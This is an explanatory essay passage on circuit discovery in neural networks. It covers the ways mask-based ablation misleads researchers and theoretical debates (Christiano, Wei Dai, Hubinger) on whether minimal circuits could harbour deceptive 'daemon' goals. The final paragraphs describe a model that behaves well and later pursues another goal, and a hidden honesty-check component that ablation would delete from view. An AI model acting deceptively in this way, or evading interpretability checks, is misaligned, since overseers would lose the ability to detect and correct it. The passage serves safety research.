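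In a second example, the task is to close an angle bracket. Removing the outputs of one attention layer from the full model lowered the probability of the right answer from 55% to 1.5%. Under ordinary masking, removing the same outputs from the circuit left the probability near 100%. Someone who experimented only on the circuit would conclude that this layer was unnecessary. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that uses masks to find subnetworks.

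Their own decomposition is not fully robust either. The 150-component circuit fell below the full model's probability in the adversarial test, and longer searches for damaging combinations broke the whole decomposition. But complete robustness might be the wrong goal. An adversary can combine tiny disturbances from unused parts that would never occur together in normal operation, so even a good explanation could fail the test. Braun and colleagues don't know how strict the test should be, but they suggest basing it on the changes researchers want to make to a model.

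### Would the smallest circuit be free of unintended goals?

The smallest mechanism that performs a task might be safer than a larger one, because it would have no room for anything else. In *Open question* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a theoretical version of this idea, in which the mechanism is the circuit with the fewest logic gates. He asked whether such a circuit could be a "daemon", meaning a system that has its own goals and performs the task only because this serves them. Under different conditions, a daemon might stop performing the task and pursue those goals at its user's expense.

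Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would not be a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether performing well serves its goals. If the answer is always yes, a circuit with fewer gates could perform the task without that reasoning. He had no proof, and one obstacle he pointed out was that a daemon's computation could be so scrambled that no efficient method could extract the useful part, even if a smaller circuit existed.

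Wei Dai replied with an example of a different kind of unintended goal. Suppose the task is to do as well as humans at passing on genes in a certain range of environments. A small circuit might pursue food and friendship directly, because working out every action from the goal of passing on genes would take more computation. In a new environment, it would keep pursuing food and friendship even if they no longer helped it pass on genes. Christiano agreed, and said his argument applied only to systems that perform the task as a means to some other end.

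In 2019 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued that even this narrower hope could fail. His argument has three steps:

1. Take a large collection of tasks, such as classifying images according to examples supplied with each task. With enough tasks, storing every answer would take more gates than a general learning procedure, so the smallest circuit for the whole collection has to learn while it runs.
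2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the learning procedure produces a deceptive model, one that behaves well at first but pursues another goal later.
3. Combine the collection into a single task. The smallest circuit for that task contains the learning procedure, so on some inputs it produces and runs the deceptive model.

The outer circuit has no unnecessary gates, but the models it finds aren't necessarily small, because the quickest way to search for a model may not find the one with the fewest gates.

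The argument depends on its first two assumptions, and Hubinger did not prove that such a collection of tasks exists. One critic asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all instead of containing good rules for each type of task. A later commenter on Christiano's post accepted the counterexample but questioned whether the search for small circuits causes the problem, since the deception comes from the unrestricted inner search. The problem might disappear if the inner search also had to favor computation that uses few resources, but the commenter was unsure whether this could work.

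Finding a small circuit inside a trained model is a different problem, and Christiano's reasoning suggests it carries a risk. The model might contain a part that checks whether to perform the task honestly and outputs "yes" on every input the researchers use. Mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average, would then change nothing, so the mask search would delete the part. The extracted circuit would look free of unintended goals even though the full model still had them.
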